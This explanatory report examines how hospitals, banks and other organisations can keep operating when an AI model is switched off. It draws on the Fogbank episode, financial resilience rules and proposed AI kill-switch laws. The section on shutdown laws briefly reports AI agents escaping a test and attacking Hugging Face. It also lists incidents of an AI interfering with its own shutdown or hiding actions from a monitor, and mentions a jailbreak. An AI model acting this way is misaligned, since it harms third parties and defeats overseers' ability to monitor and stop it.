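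Firms that use AI can repeat these mistakes. If a firm keeps its only copies of its prompts, reference documents and past conversations on a provider's platform, it may lose access to them on the day it loses the model. A backup in the same account would be lost too. The firm needs a copy with a different company or on its own machines, and a list showing every task that uses AI, which model does it and who can take over. A printed list is enough, as long as someone updates it.

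The daily backups in Daejeon preserved data, but to restore services, engineers still had to find machines, install software, load the data and reconnect everything. An organisation can find out in advance how long this takes only by practising restoring a system from its backup on different machines.

### How engineers relearned the Fogbank process

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. After production ended, the government dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, planned to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank.

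GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes what the NNSA had left. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The agency recognised the risk and planned three precautions, but carried out none of them properly:

- It meant to open a new factory in March 2005, which would give staff two years to relearn the process. The factory opened about a year late.
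- It meant to practise in the pilot plant during construction. It stopped paying for this in 2003, when other weapons programmes needed the money, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned.
- It considered an easier substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. It returned to the substitute only in 2007.

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby and maintain its technicians' skills. Accounts that give a total of $92 million count the substitute twice.

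The bad batches lacked an impurity that Fogbank needed to work as intended. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new material came out purer than the old. This explanation comes from an account that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, published in its own journal in 2009, as summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. According to Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, an editorial for software developers, modern cleaning methods had removed the impurity, and engineers spent months working out why the new material performed poorly.

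The original staff never recorded the role of this impurity because their cruder cleaning always left enough of it behind, so they never had to control it. Even a complete archive of their documents would have lacked this fact. Once the new team understood the problem, it worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added that amount, and began to measure it.

### Know-how that people do not write down

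People often can't fully explain what they know how to do. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) call such know-how tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that exists in people "rather than words, equations, or diagrams". Drawing on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections, they argue that it is crucial even in a field with thorough science behind it. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country could develop them again, but it would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it.

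The role of the impurity in Fogbank was harder to preserve than tacit knowledge. A retired technician who had a feel for when a batch was ready could have shown someone, but nobody could have passed on the impurity's role because nobody knew about it. Only continued production would have kept the impurity in the process, or revealed the problem as soon as someone changed the cleaning method.

Los Alamos was already trying to save its designers' know-how when MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that weapons scientists had started an archive because they feared that Cold War skills were fading. The laboratory's current programme has made more than 100 video recordings of experienced staff in eight years, according to *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026), an article in the laboratory's magazine. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, recalls that knowledge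 used to pass "from one brain to another" and says that "now a lot of it is gone".

Gibson's article also reports that a new online guide saves each new employee on one project an estimated 55 hours of searching. One of the laboratory's physicists says people in weapons design physics need 5 to 10 years to become truly productive. Better documents can shorten that period a little, but most of it is practice alongside people who already know the work.

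### Whether the Fogbank process was really lost

In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had ever forgotten the recipe for Fogbank. It attributed its difficulties to the usual problems of starting up a complex factory, although it conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made the start-up harder. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

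Some outside groups also played down the loss of expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's report shows terrible management, not missing skill. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that the government only had to give the problem some emphasis. All sides had a stake in whether expertise had been lost. The NNSA wanted to look competent, and supporters of a new warhead had used the Fogbank story to argue that the old ones were becoming impossible to maintain. Nuclear Watch New Mexico rejects that conclusion.

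The dates support part of each account. The new factory opened around March 2006, and the NNSA was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years of production, as the agency had originally planned. The agency needed that time because it had lost people and records, but bad management made the warheads late.

The engineers also had a pilot plant, some records, old Fogbank to study, and tens of millions of dollars, advantages that others may lack. The Navy could wait because it kept its old warheads in service by replacing ageing parts. A hospital would probably relearn how to write discharge summaries much faster than the NNSA relearned how to make Fogbank, but its patients could not wait two years. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) develops the idea of uninvention further and treats permanent loss as possible but not inevitable.

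### How an AI user could lose a Fogbank

Suppose the model that drafts a hospital's discharge summaries lists every medicine the hospital stopped, although nobody asked it to. Family doctors come to rely on the list to cancel repeat prescriptions. When the model is switched off, hospital doctors go back to the official template, which asks only for current medicines. They fill it in correctly, but some patients keep taking drugs they should have stopped.

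The hospital would have no record of the model's helpful habit, just as the NNSA had no record of the impurity's role. The hospital could still discover the habit by comparing the new summaries with some of the model's old ones. Saved samples of the model's work therefore protect against mistakes that no manual can prevent. A random sample is best, because staff who choose the examples will pick ones that show features they have already noticed.

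A model's makers cannot write out everything it has learned, but they can copy its weights exactly, perhaps in a few hours, which nobody can do with a retired engineer's knowledge. Losing a model is worse in one way, because experienced staff usually leave one at a time, over years, and can train successors, whereas Claude Fable 5 disappeared for all its users in a single evening.

### What to keep outside the system

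Machine-checked proofs are unusual because they contain everything needed to recheck them. Most work needs several kinds of record, each covering something the others miss.

| What to keep | What people can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data, in formats that ordinary software can open | Continue with current cases | What the data meant to the people who used it |
| Source code, with its history of changes | Repair or rebuild conventional software | The machines and other programs it needs |
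| Prompts and configurations | Set up another model, or recover rules that exist nowhere else | What the old model did without instructions |
| Decision logs | Explain and correct past decisions | The true reason, if the model gave a false one |
| Samples of the model's work | Find out what a replacement gets wrong | Rare cases |
| Plain-language explanations | Train new staff | Tacit knowledge |
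| Working older tools | Continue at once, with lower quality | Anything that has changed since people last used them |
| Weights | Run the same model again | Hardware, software, safeguards and permission |

Prompts need more care than they usually get, because firms now change their rules by editing them. A bank might add a line telling its assistant to send any refund above $500 to a manager. If nobody writes this rule into the staff handbook, the bank loses it when the assistant is switched off. The saved prompt should include a date, the name of the model, and a note of who changed it and why.

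A decision log needs to record the input, the output, the model version, and the name of the person who approved the result. Without this log, a benefits office whose model is switched off could not answer appeals against last month's decisions. The model's explanation is worth saving, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, so the office also needs the facts of each case to decide it again.

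Plain-language explanations work best if someone tests them, for example by asking a colleague who has never done the task to do it from the document alone, with the AI off. Every question the colleague has to ask reveals a gap in the document. The AI system can write the first draft before it is switched off, but it may leave out what everyone takes for granted, as people do.

Thorough records can be valuable for decades. Los Alamos still uses production records from Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado whose staff documented every process in detail (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The same issue of the laboratory's magazine describes a new difficulty in finding anything among millions of documents. The laboratory has built an AI chatbot, Terrier, that searches more than two million of them. Its manager estimates that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight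 decades of documents.

An organisation that did this with a provider's model could find after a shutdown that it still had all its records but could not search them. It can easily reduce this risk by saving the keywords and summaries that the AI system produces. These are ordinary text, so staff can use them as an index for conventional search software. The index will be cruder than the chatbot, but it will still work after a shutdown.

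Older tools decay if nobody runs them. Desmond warns that people begin to forget how software fits together almost as soon as work on it stops. Before 2000, organisations had to bring back retired programmers to fix old code that stored years as two digits. Desmond recommends "revival documentation" that describes how to set a system up again, but adds that it will never capture everything. Running the old tool on real cases once a month would expose gaps in the documentation.

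### What public code archives could restore

Two large archives preserve software for everyone. Software Heritage, a non-profit project that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, collects publicly available source code and its history of changes, which is valuable because programmers often explain a change when they save it. If a code-hosting website closes, people can get the code from the archive. In 2020, Software Heritage copied the public projects on the hosting service Bitbucket that used an older system for tracking changes, before Bitbucket deleted all projects using that system.

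After an AI shutdown, a firm could get the open-source parts of its older tools from Software Heritage, but not private code, which includes most of what a hospital or bank has written for itself. The archive also doesn't preserve running services, so an engineer would still have to assemble the right versions of everything the code depends on.

GitHub made its Arctic archive for a far more distant future. It took a snapshot of active public projects on 2 February 2020 and stored about 21 terabytes on reels of film in a former coal mine in Norway's Svalbard islands. The film needs no electricity, and GitHub expects it to last 1,000 years. The snapshot leaves out the projects' earlier history.

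This archive would be almost no use in the first weeks of a shutdown, since someone would have to fetch, scan and decode the reels. The code also lacks nearly seven years of security fixes. Its unusual merit is that people wrote nearly all of the code and at some point understood it, because the snapshot predates ChatGPT by almost three years. But GitHub left out non-text files larger than 100 kilobytes, so the archive would not contain the weights of any large model.

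### What preserved weights could restore

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights is cheap, because even a model with a trillion weights fits on one hard drive, but the chips needed to run it are expensive.

The promise would help most after an ordinary retirement or an accident. If Anthropic withdrew an old model and later found that a hospital still needed it, the company could bring it back. But customers have no right to demand this and cannot run the weights themselves. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, so it gives customers no protection if Anthropic goes bankrupt, and nobody else may be able to run the model then.

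To restore the product that customers used, engineers need the software that runs the model, its settings and its safeguards, as well as its weights. If they restored Claude Fable 5 from its weights but had lost its classifiers, they would get something closer to Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic kept from the public.

If the model itself is the danger, nobody can use the weights to resume work, however well the company has stored them. The company may still be right to keep them, because investigators need the model to find out what went wrong and the law may require the company to preserve it. But a thief who copied the weights would have the dangerous model without having to train it. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's terms, someone with a stored copy can copy the model instead of reinventing it, so destroying every copy would make the model harder to bring back. Destroying the copies would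 still not uninvent the model if the company kept the training data, the code and the staff who built it.

A company that keeps such weights can store them encrypted on machines with no network connection, and require several people to agree before anyone opens them. The hospital that used the model can treat archived weights as one way to get it back after an accident, but its plans for a shutdown on safety grounds should assume that the weights do not exist.

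## Finance: rules that require a plan for losing a supplier

Banks and insurers in Britain and the European Union have less choice than many organisations about how carefully they prepare for losing an AI system, because financial regulators already require them to plan for the loss of technology they rely on. Regulators wrote these rules mainly with data centres, software and payment networks in mind. But according to Shelby, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said explicitly that the rules cover AI like any other technology, and it does not intend to write separate ones.

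### The British rules, step by step

The FCA shares this work with the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. A firm under their rules has to do four things:

1. Identify its important business services. These are services to people outside the firm whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. Sending a customer's payment would normally count, but running the bank's own payroll would not.
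2. Set an impact tolerance for each service, meaning the most disruption that customers or markets could bear. It must include a length of time, and the firm can add other measures.
3. Map the people, technology, data, buildings and suppliers that each service needs.
4. Test whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, and fix what fails.

Firms have had to meet these tolerances since 2025. They choose the tolerances and scenarios themselves, though supervisors can challenge the choices.

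The tolerance applies even when a firm switches off its own system for a good reason. *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that a bank that takes systems offline to contain an intruder may push an important service past its tolerance, with regulatory consequences. A bank that stopped a misbehaving AI model could also exceed its tolerance unless it had a working fallback, so a bank without one has an extra reason to leave the model on.

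### Exit plans in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. Like the British rules, it requires firms to manage and test their technology. It also requires an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. Firms must identify alternatives and plan how to move their data and operations to another supplier, or back in-house, without interrupting service to customers. They must document, test and review the plan.

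Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside companies caused a third of the technology failures covered in the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

DORA also requires contracts for these services to include a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps working while the customer moves. That helps when a bank and its supplier disagree over price, but it would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours. To prepare for a shutdown, a bank needs both a plan for moving to a new supplier and a way to keep working until it has moved.

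Suppliers of other services fall under separate EU guidelines, which the European Banking Authority revised in September 2026. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* explains that these also require exit strategies for critical functions and aim to stop financial firms from becoming "empty shells" that have handed over most of their work. A bank could also become an empty shell by handing too much work to AI, even if all its contracts are in order.

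### Oversight of shared suppliers

A bank can plan for a supplier's failure but cannot inspect everything the supplier depends on. British and EU authorities can therefore designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

Britain took years to designate suppliers as critical third parties. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that it might need direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created the powers in 2023. The first four designations, which covered parts of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026).

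The EU designated 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The list still had 19 names in September 2026, when ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026) reported that Deutsche Telekom was on it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among those 19 or the nine British designations.

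In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud companies, and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The cloud designations may still cover some AI, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host models for banks. But the Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, limits oversight to the systemic services each company provides to finance. It names the companies but not those services, so it is unclear whether hosted AI models count.

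Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict. They must also keep regulators and customers informed during an incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In a shutdown, a bank that knows whether a model will be gone for two days or two months can decide whether to wait or switch to another supplier. But British regulators could not have kept Fable 5 running against an American order. Their reach may be limited even in ordinary times, because many of these suppliers have American parents. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) raises the same doubt about the EU's powers over cloud providers.

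### Why a trustworthy system can still be a risk

Most AI rules and standards, such as the EU's AI Act, cover whether a system is safe, fair, accurate and well documented. Shelby argues that a system can meet all of these requirements and still leave a firm with no way to do the work when it stops. A lending model might treat every applicant fairly and explain each decision, but if the bank has no other way to assess loans, it can't lend once the provider withdraws the model.

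Banks often overlook the risk of losing an AI supplier because a model-risk committee checks AI for errors and bias while a separate operations team plans for outages. The two rarely share a list of systems, so the committee may approve a model that the operations team doesn't know about.

Shelby suggests adding AI to the list the operations team already keeps, and ranking each use by how much an important service needs it and how easily something else could replace it.

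| Tier | Importance to the service | Replacement | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Tell the board, plan for the loss, and build a replacement |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler method | Practise using the replacement |
| 3 | Low | None | Make sure that important services don't come to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | Readily available | Ordinary monitoring |

The ranking depends on whether the fallback would work. Shelby calls a fallback that nobody staffs or practises "fictional", and a use that relies on one belongs in tier 1 even if it is listed in tier 2. No test data support the framework, and Shelby acknowledges that the categories are a matter of judgement. A firm can avoid the expense of tier 1 by being optimistic about its staff, so the ranking means little unless the firm has tested the fallback in a drill.

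### A bank loses its fraud screening

A hypothetical bank's customers send 200,000 payments a day. An AI model from an outside provider scores every payment and holds the most suspicious 0.5%, or 1,000 a day, until a person checks them. A trained reviewer can check 50 a day, so the bank keeps 20 reviewers on duty.

The important business service here is sending payments, which depends on fraud screening, customer records, the login system and the reviewers. The bank sets a tolerance of 24 hours for any payment it holds. In its test scenario, the provider withdraws the model on a payday morning and can't say when it will return.

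The bank has kept its old screening software, which follows fixed rules, such as holding any large payment to a new recipient. The old software is cruder and should hold 2% of payments, or 4,000 a day. The bank would borrow 60 people from its complaints department, giving it 80 reviewers, enough to check all 4,000. The plan looks sound, and if it works as written, this is a tier 2 dependency.

Then the bank runs a drill:

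| | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start the old software | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Payments held | 4,000 a day | 6,000 a day |
| Borrowed staff able to work | 60 | 30 |
| Payments each of them checks | 50 a day | 30 a day |
| Total the bank can check | 4,000 a day | 1,900 a day |

Nobody had updated the fixed rules in 18 months, and customers' habits had changed, so the software stopped many more harmless payments. Of the 60 people on the list, 15 had left the bank and 15 could not log in to the screening system. The other 30 were slow because they were out of practice.

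If reviewers take the oldest payments first and work at a steady rate around the clock, the delay is

wait = time since screening restarted × (payments held per day ÷ payments checked per day − 1)

With the drill's figures, the expression in brackets is 6,000 ÷ 1,900 − 1, or about 2.16. A payment put on hold 11 hours after screening restarts waits almost 24 hours, and later ones wait longer than the tolerance allows. After a week, 28,700 payments are waiting.

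The bank can avoid the delay by holding only the 1,900 riskiest payments a day and letting the rest through. Suppose criminals attempt £500,000 of fraud a day, and the AI model stops 90% of it. The old software would stop 70% if people checked every payment it held, but only 45% if they checked 1,900. Daily losses would then rise from £50,000 to £275,000, while the bank stayed well within its 24-hour tolerance. The bank needs a second limit, on the amount lost to fraud, to expose this problem.

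Most of the faults take little work to fix. The bank can update the rules every month, correct the staff list and renew the logins. Having 60 people each practise for four days a year would take 240 working days, a little more than one full-time employee works in a year. With these fixes, the bank might reach the 4,000 checks a day in its plan.

A long shutdown would still strain the complaints department. Suppose the exit plan allows eight weeks to sign a contract with another provider, check its security and test its model on past payments. The department would be without its 60 borrowed staff throughout, just as customers complained about delayed payments. British firms normally have 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment, so the first replies would be due after about three weeks, while those staff were still away. The bank could have found this conflict at the mapping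 stage by checking whether two plans relied on the same people.

### What firms report about their plans

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance in October 2026. It covered 196 firms, of which 86% used AI. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, and these results do not represent the whole industry, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Comparisons with 2024 also need care because different firms took part.

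Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms considered highly important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of these outside systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Limited knowledge of a system makes it harder for a firm to judge what a replacement would have to do.

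Many firms also use the same suppliers. The three largest sellers of access to models accounted for 54% of reported relationships, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). CMS's *BoE/FCA* put the figure at 44% in 2024. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans.

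Shelby notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across the G20 countries, has reached conclusions similar to the Bank of England's about the danger of relying on a few AI suppliers. In the British survey, 40% of firms rated their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within three years.

These figures support the objection that compliance can become paperwork. A firm can write an exit plan and have a committee approve it without learning that half the people named in it have left. In October 2026 the FCA told firms to plan for failure and keep fallback options, and warned them not to treat human oversight as a "box-ticking exercise", according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Firms also choose their own scenarios, so they can pick a mild one, such as a four-hour outage at one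 provider while its rival works normally.

Even so, a time limit gives supervisors something definite to check. They can ask a bank to switch to its old software one morning and count the payments it has cleared by evening. Most AI systems don't need such a test, which limits the expense. Firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly important. If 53% of those come from outside suppliers, the systems that are both highly important and supplied from outside make up less than 4% of all AI systems in the survey. Ten firms reported 62% of the highly important systems, so supervisors could cover much of the risk by starting with those firms.

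The survey also suggests that many firms could still fall back on people. Although 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions, only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. But people who approve an AI's recommendations may not be able to do the work unaided, and experiments with programmers suggest that people can fail to learn a skill if AI does the task for them.

### When every bank leaves at once

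An exit plan that works for one bank can fail when many banks have to switch at once. Suppose twelve banks use the same AI provider for fraud screening, and each plans to move to the same rival within eight weeks. The rival has enough engineers to connect two banks at a time. If the provider shuts down, the rival needs six rounds of eight weeks, so the last two banks wait 48 weeks. Each bank's plan was sound on its own, but the banks overlooked the common-cause failure created by relying on the same rival.

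Supervisors are better placed to notice this than any single bank. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. If supervisors also collect the name of the replacement in each exit plan, they can count how many banks expect help from the same company and ask that company how many it could take on. They could also run a joint exercise in which every bank loses the same model provider on the same morning and has to call its intended replacement. The replacements would also have to take part and say which customers they would serve first.

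Banks could choose different replacements, but they may still have few to choose from. In December 2026, a panel of AI experts convened by the Bank of England warned that the ability to replace suppliers would probably grow more slowly than the use of AI, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England*. The panel included staff from Amazon and Microsoft, who had little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for customers to leave. If all frontier models stopped, the twelve banks would need their old software and reviewers for as long as the shutdown lasted.

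Suppliers can remove some of the shared weak points. Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. This costs more than using one cloud. Noam argues in *Into the next generation of digital protection* that technology companies will spend too little on such protection as long as they don't have to pay for the losses their failures cause others.

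Reconnecting to a restored supplier can also overload it. Noam describes a 2023 outage at the internet company Cloudflare in which many services came back online at the same moment and overwhelmed other systems, causing them to fail too. Twelve banks that reconnect to a restored model on the same morning, each with a week of unchecked payments, could overwhelm their provider in the same way. An exit plan therefore also needs to include an agreed order for reconnecting and a limit on how fast each bank sends its backlog.

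### A model that keeps answering but gets worse

A tolerance measured in hours does not help with silent degradation. If the provider switches to a weaker model, or criminals change their methods, the fraud screen will keep running but miss more fraud. Shelby considers this the most important difference between failures of AI and those of other technology. DORA partly addresses the problem by requiring exit strategies to allow for a decline in a supplier's quality, but a bank has to notice the decline before it can act.

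Shelby proposes setting a tolerance for correctness as well as for time. The bank would decide in advance how bad the results can get before it treats the model as failed and switches to the fallback. It would then regularly test the model on cases whose answers it already knows.

The invented bank could mix records of 200 past frauds into a test run every week. A model that stops 90% of fraud should catch about 180 of them. The count will vary by chance but should almost never fall below 165, so the bank could investigate if it does, and declare the model failed at 150. The old software would catch about 140 if its 70% rate holds, so switching to it earlier would probably make the screening worse.

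This test needs only the model's answers, so the bank can run it even when the provider keeps everything else secret. It works less well against new kinds of fraud. Customers may take weeks to notice and report a theft, and until they do, the bank has no known cases to add. The bank can shorten this delay by having reviewers check a small random sample of the payments the model lets through, which would also keep the reviewers in practice.

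Few banks seem to watch their models this closely. In a survey of 300 banking leaders, 19% had real-time monitoring for declining performance, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset limits, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). The survey came from FT Longitude, Microsoft and SAS, and SAS sells software for managing AI models, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses. But the British regulators' survey had a similar result, with firms reporting more checks before they start using a system than afterwards.

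## Laws on switching AI off and what they say about continuity

Financial rules require firms to prepare for losing a system, regardless of who switches it off. Lawmakers drafting AI rules have mostly started with the power to switch it off. A complete law would specify who may order a shutdown and who must keep services running afterwards. Existing laws partly cover the first point and hardly cover the second.

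Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. He counted any text that lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires a developer to build in the ability to stop. Some of the seven are narrow. California's AI Transparency Act counts because a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

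Perez also looked at American continuity rules for health data, electricity grids and banks. They cover emergency operations and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. He concludes that the AI laws and bills "come no closer" to requiring this. China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots do require providers to notify users before a service ends, which gives users time to prepare but doesn't provide them with a replacement.

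General resilience rules may fill part of the gap. An article on Mondaq argues that the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June made a government shutdown of AI a foreseeable risk. British organisations that must already plan for foreseeable disruption could therefore face penalties for ignoring that risk.

### Who may order a stop

The table compares four proposals with the three laws that apply to running systems. SB 1047 was a California bill on the largest AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In Britain, an MP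 has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

| Law or proposal | Who may stop a system | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The organisation using a high-risk system; authorities can force a withdrawal or recall | When they have reason to see a risk | Law since 2024, taking effect in stages |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
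| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or provider; state agencies can require it | After a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | On conditions it set in advance | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a "covered incident" | In a House committee |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | The company | When the company decides | Senate fast-track blocked in September 2026 |
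| British amendment | The government | On reasonable grounds to expect large-scale disruption or harm to life from a compromised system | An MP's proposal as of July 2026 |

Kennedy's approach keeps officials from misusing the switch, but a company loses revenue when it uses it. Perez found that companies sometimes stop systems anyway. In his study of 1,213 reported AI harms, private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies 58 and courts 41. In the other 972 cases, about 80%, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm. The true share of unstopped cases may be lower, because a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported.

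The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after a covered incident, such as an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A danger found before it causes harm, such as the jailbreak behind the June withdrawal, would probably not qualify.

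Even the attack that preceded the bill might not count as a covered incident. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing, and this attack began inside a test of an unreleased model.

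The British amendment would let the government act before any harm occurs. It would also allow an order against a whole data centre that runs a dangerous AI system. Such an order could shut down hospital record or payroll systems in the same building, even if they use no AI.

None of the American bills seems close to becoming law. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track Kennedy's bill on 16 September, asking whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. A House bill with the same name followed on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before its term ends in early January. Otherwise, he will have to introduce the bill again.

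Democrats will have majorities in the next Congress, but President Trump will still be in office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for kill switches in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump prefers "self-policing" by the industry. In September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary AI safety accord with no provision for halting a system.

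Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Halting only development would leave existing services running.

### Who must keep services running

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and any modified versions they controlled. A developer ordering a shutdown would have had to take into account that it "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure", but the bill would not have required anyone to reduce those disruptions.

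Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". The Act does not define "safe state". A program that ranks emergency patients could stop without damaging any data and still leave staff with an unsorted queue.

Article 15 comes closer to addressing continuity because it covers robustness, a system's ability to cope with errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A backup is therefore optional, and it is meant to keep the AI system working rather than to help a hospital manage without it.

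The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. One measure is to move operations that depend on the system to "a backup system or an earlier version of such technology". The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The Secretary could consider the backup and decide not to require it. The bill lists four actions that an emergency order may include, such as cutting off users, but doesn't list moving them to a backup. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might still be able to order it. Either way, the duties fall on large AI companies, which can send a hospital's requests to an older model but cannot supply nurses who know how to work without one.

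After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data recorded while it was running), which investigators could use to find the fault. The company would also have to tell users, such as hospitals, how the order might affect them, as far as practicable, but nobody would have to tell them when the model might return.

### A duty of minimum service

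Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services if they lose access to their AI. They would have to provide only a minimum level of service, set by rules for each sector, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. The authority that can order a shutdown would also need its own plan, because it might depend on the system it wants to stop.

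How much a hospital needs to prepare depends on the minimum service it has to provide. Suppose a hospital takes 400 scans a day, and AI does most of the first reading. A radiologist working without AI can read 50 a day, so the hospital would need eight radiologists to read them all. If only 100 scans a day are urgent, two radiologists can provide the minimum service.

But the other 300 scans a day would accumulate, leaving 8,400 waiting after four weeks. A scan that could wait a day may not be able to wait a month, so the required minimum should rise as a shutdown continues. The hospital could start with two radiologists and plan to bring in more by the second week.

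Perez would also require a delay before some AI actions become irreversible. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a company would keep deleted files recoverable for a time, so that an authorised person could intervene. He would limit this to actions that could do enough harm to justify the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

The delay helps only if it is long enough for people to notice a fault. Suppose a faulty agent orders 500 transfers an hour, and the bank holds each one for two hours. If staff stop the agent after five hours, the bank has completed 1,500 transfers and can still cancel the other 1,000. With a five-hour hold, it could have cancelled all 2,500. But pending transfers may include wages and rent, so a longer hold also leaves staff with more payments to check by hand after a shutdown.

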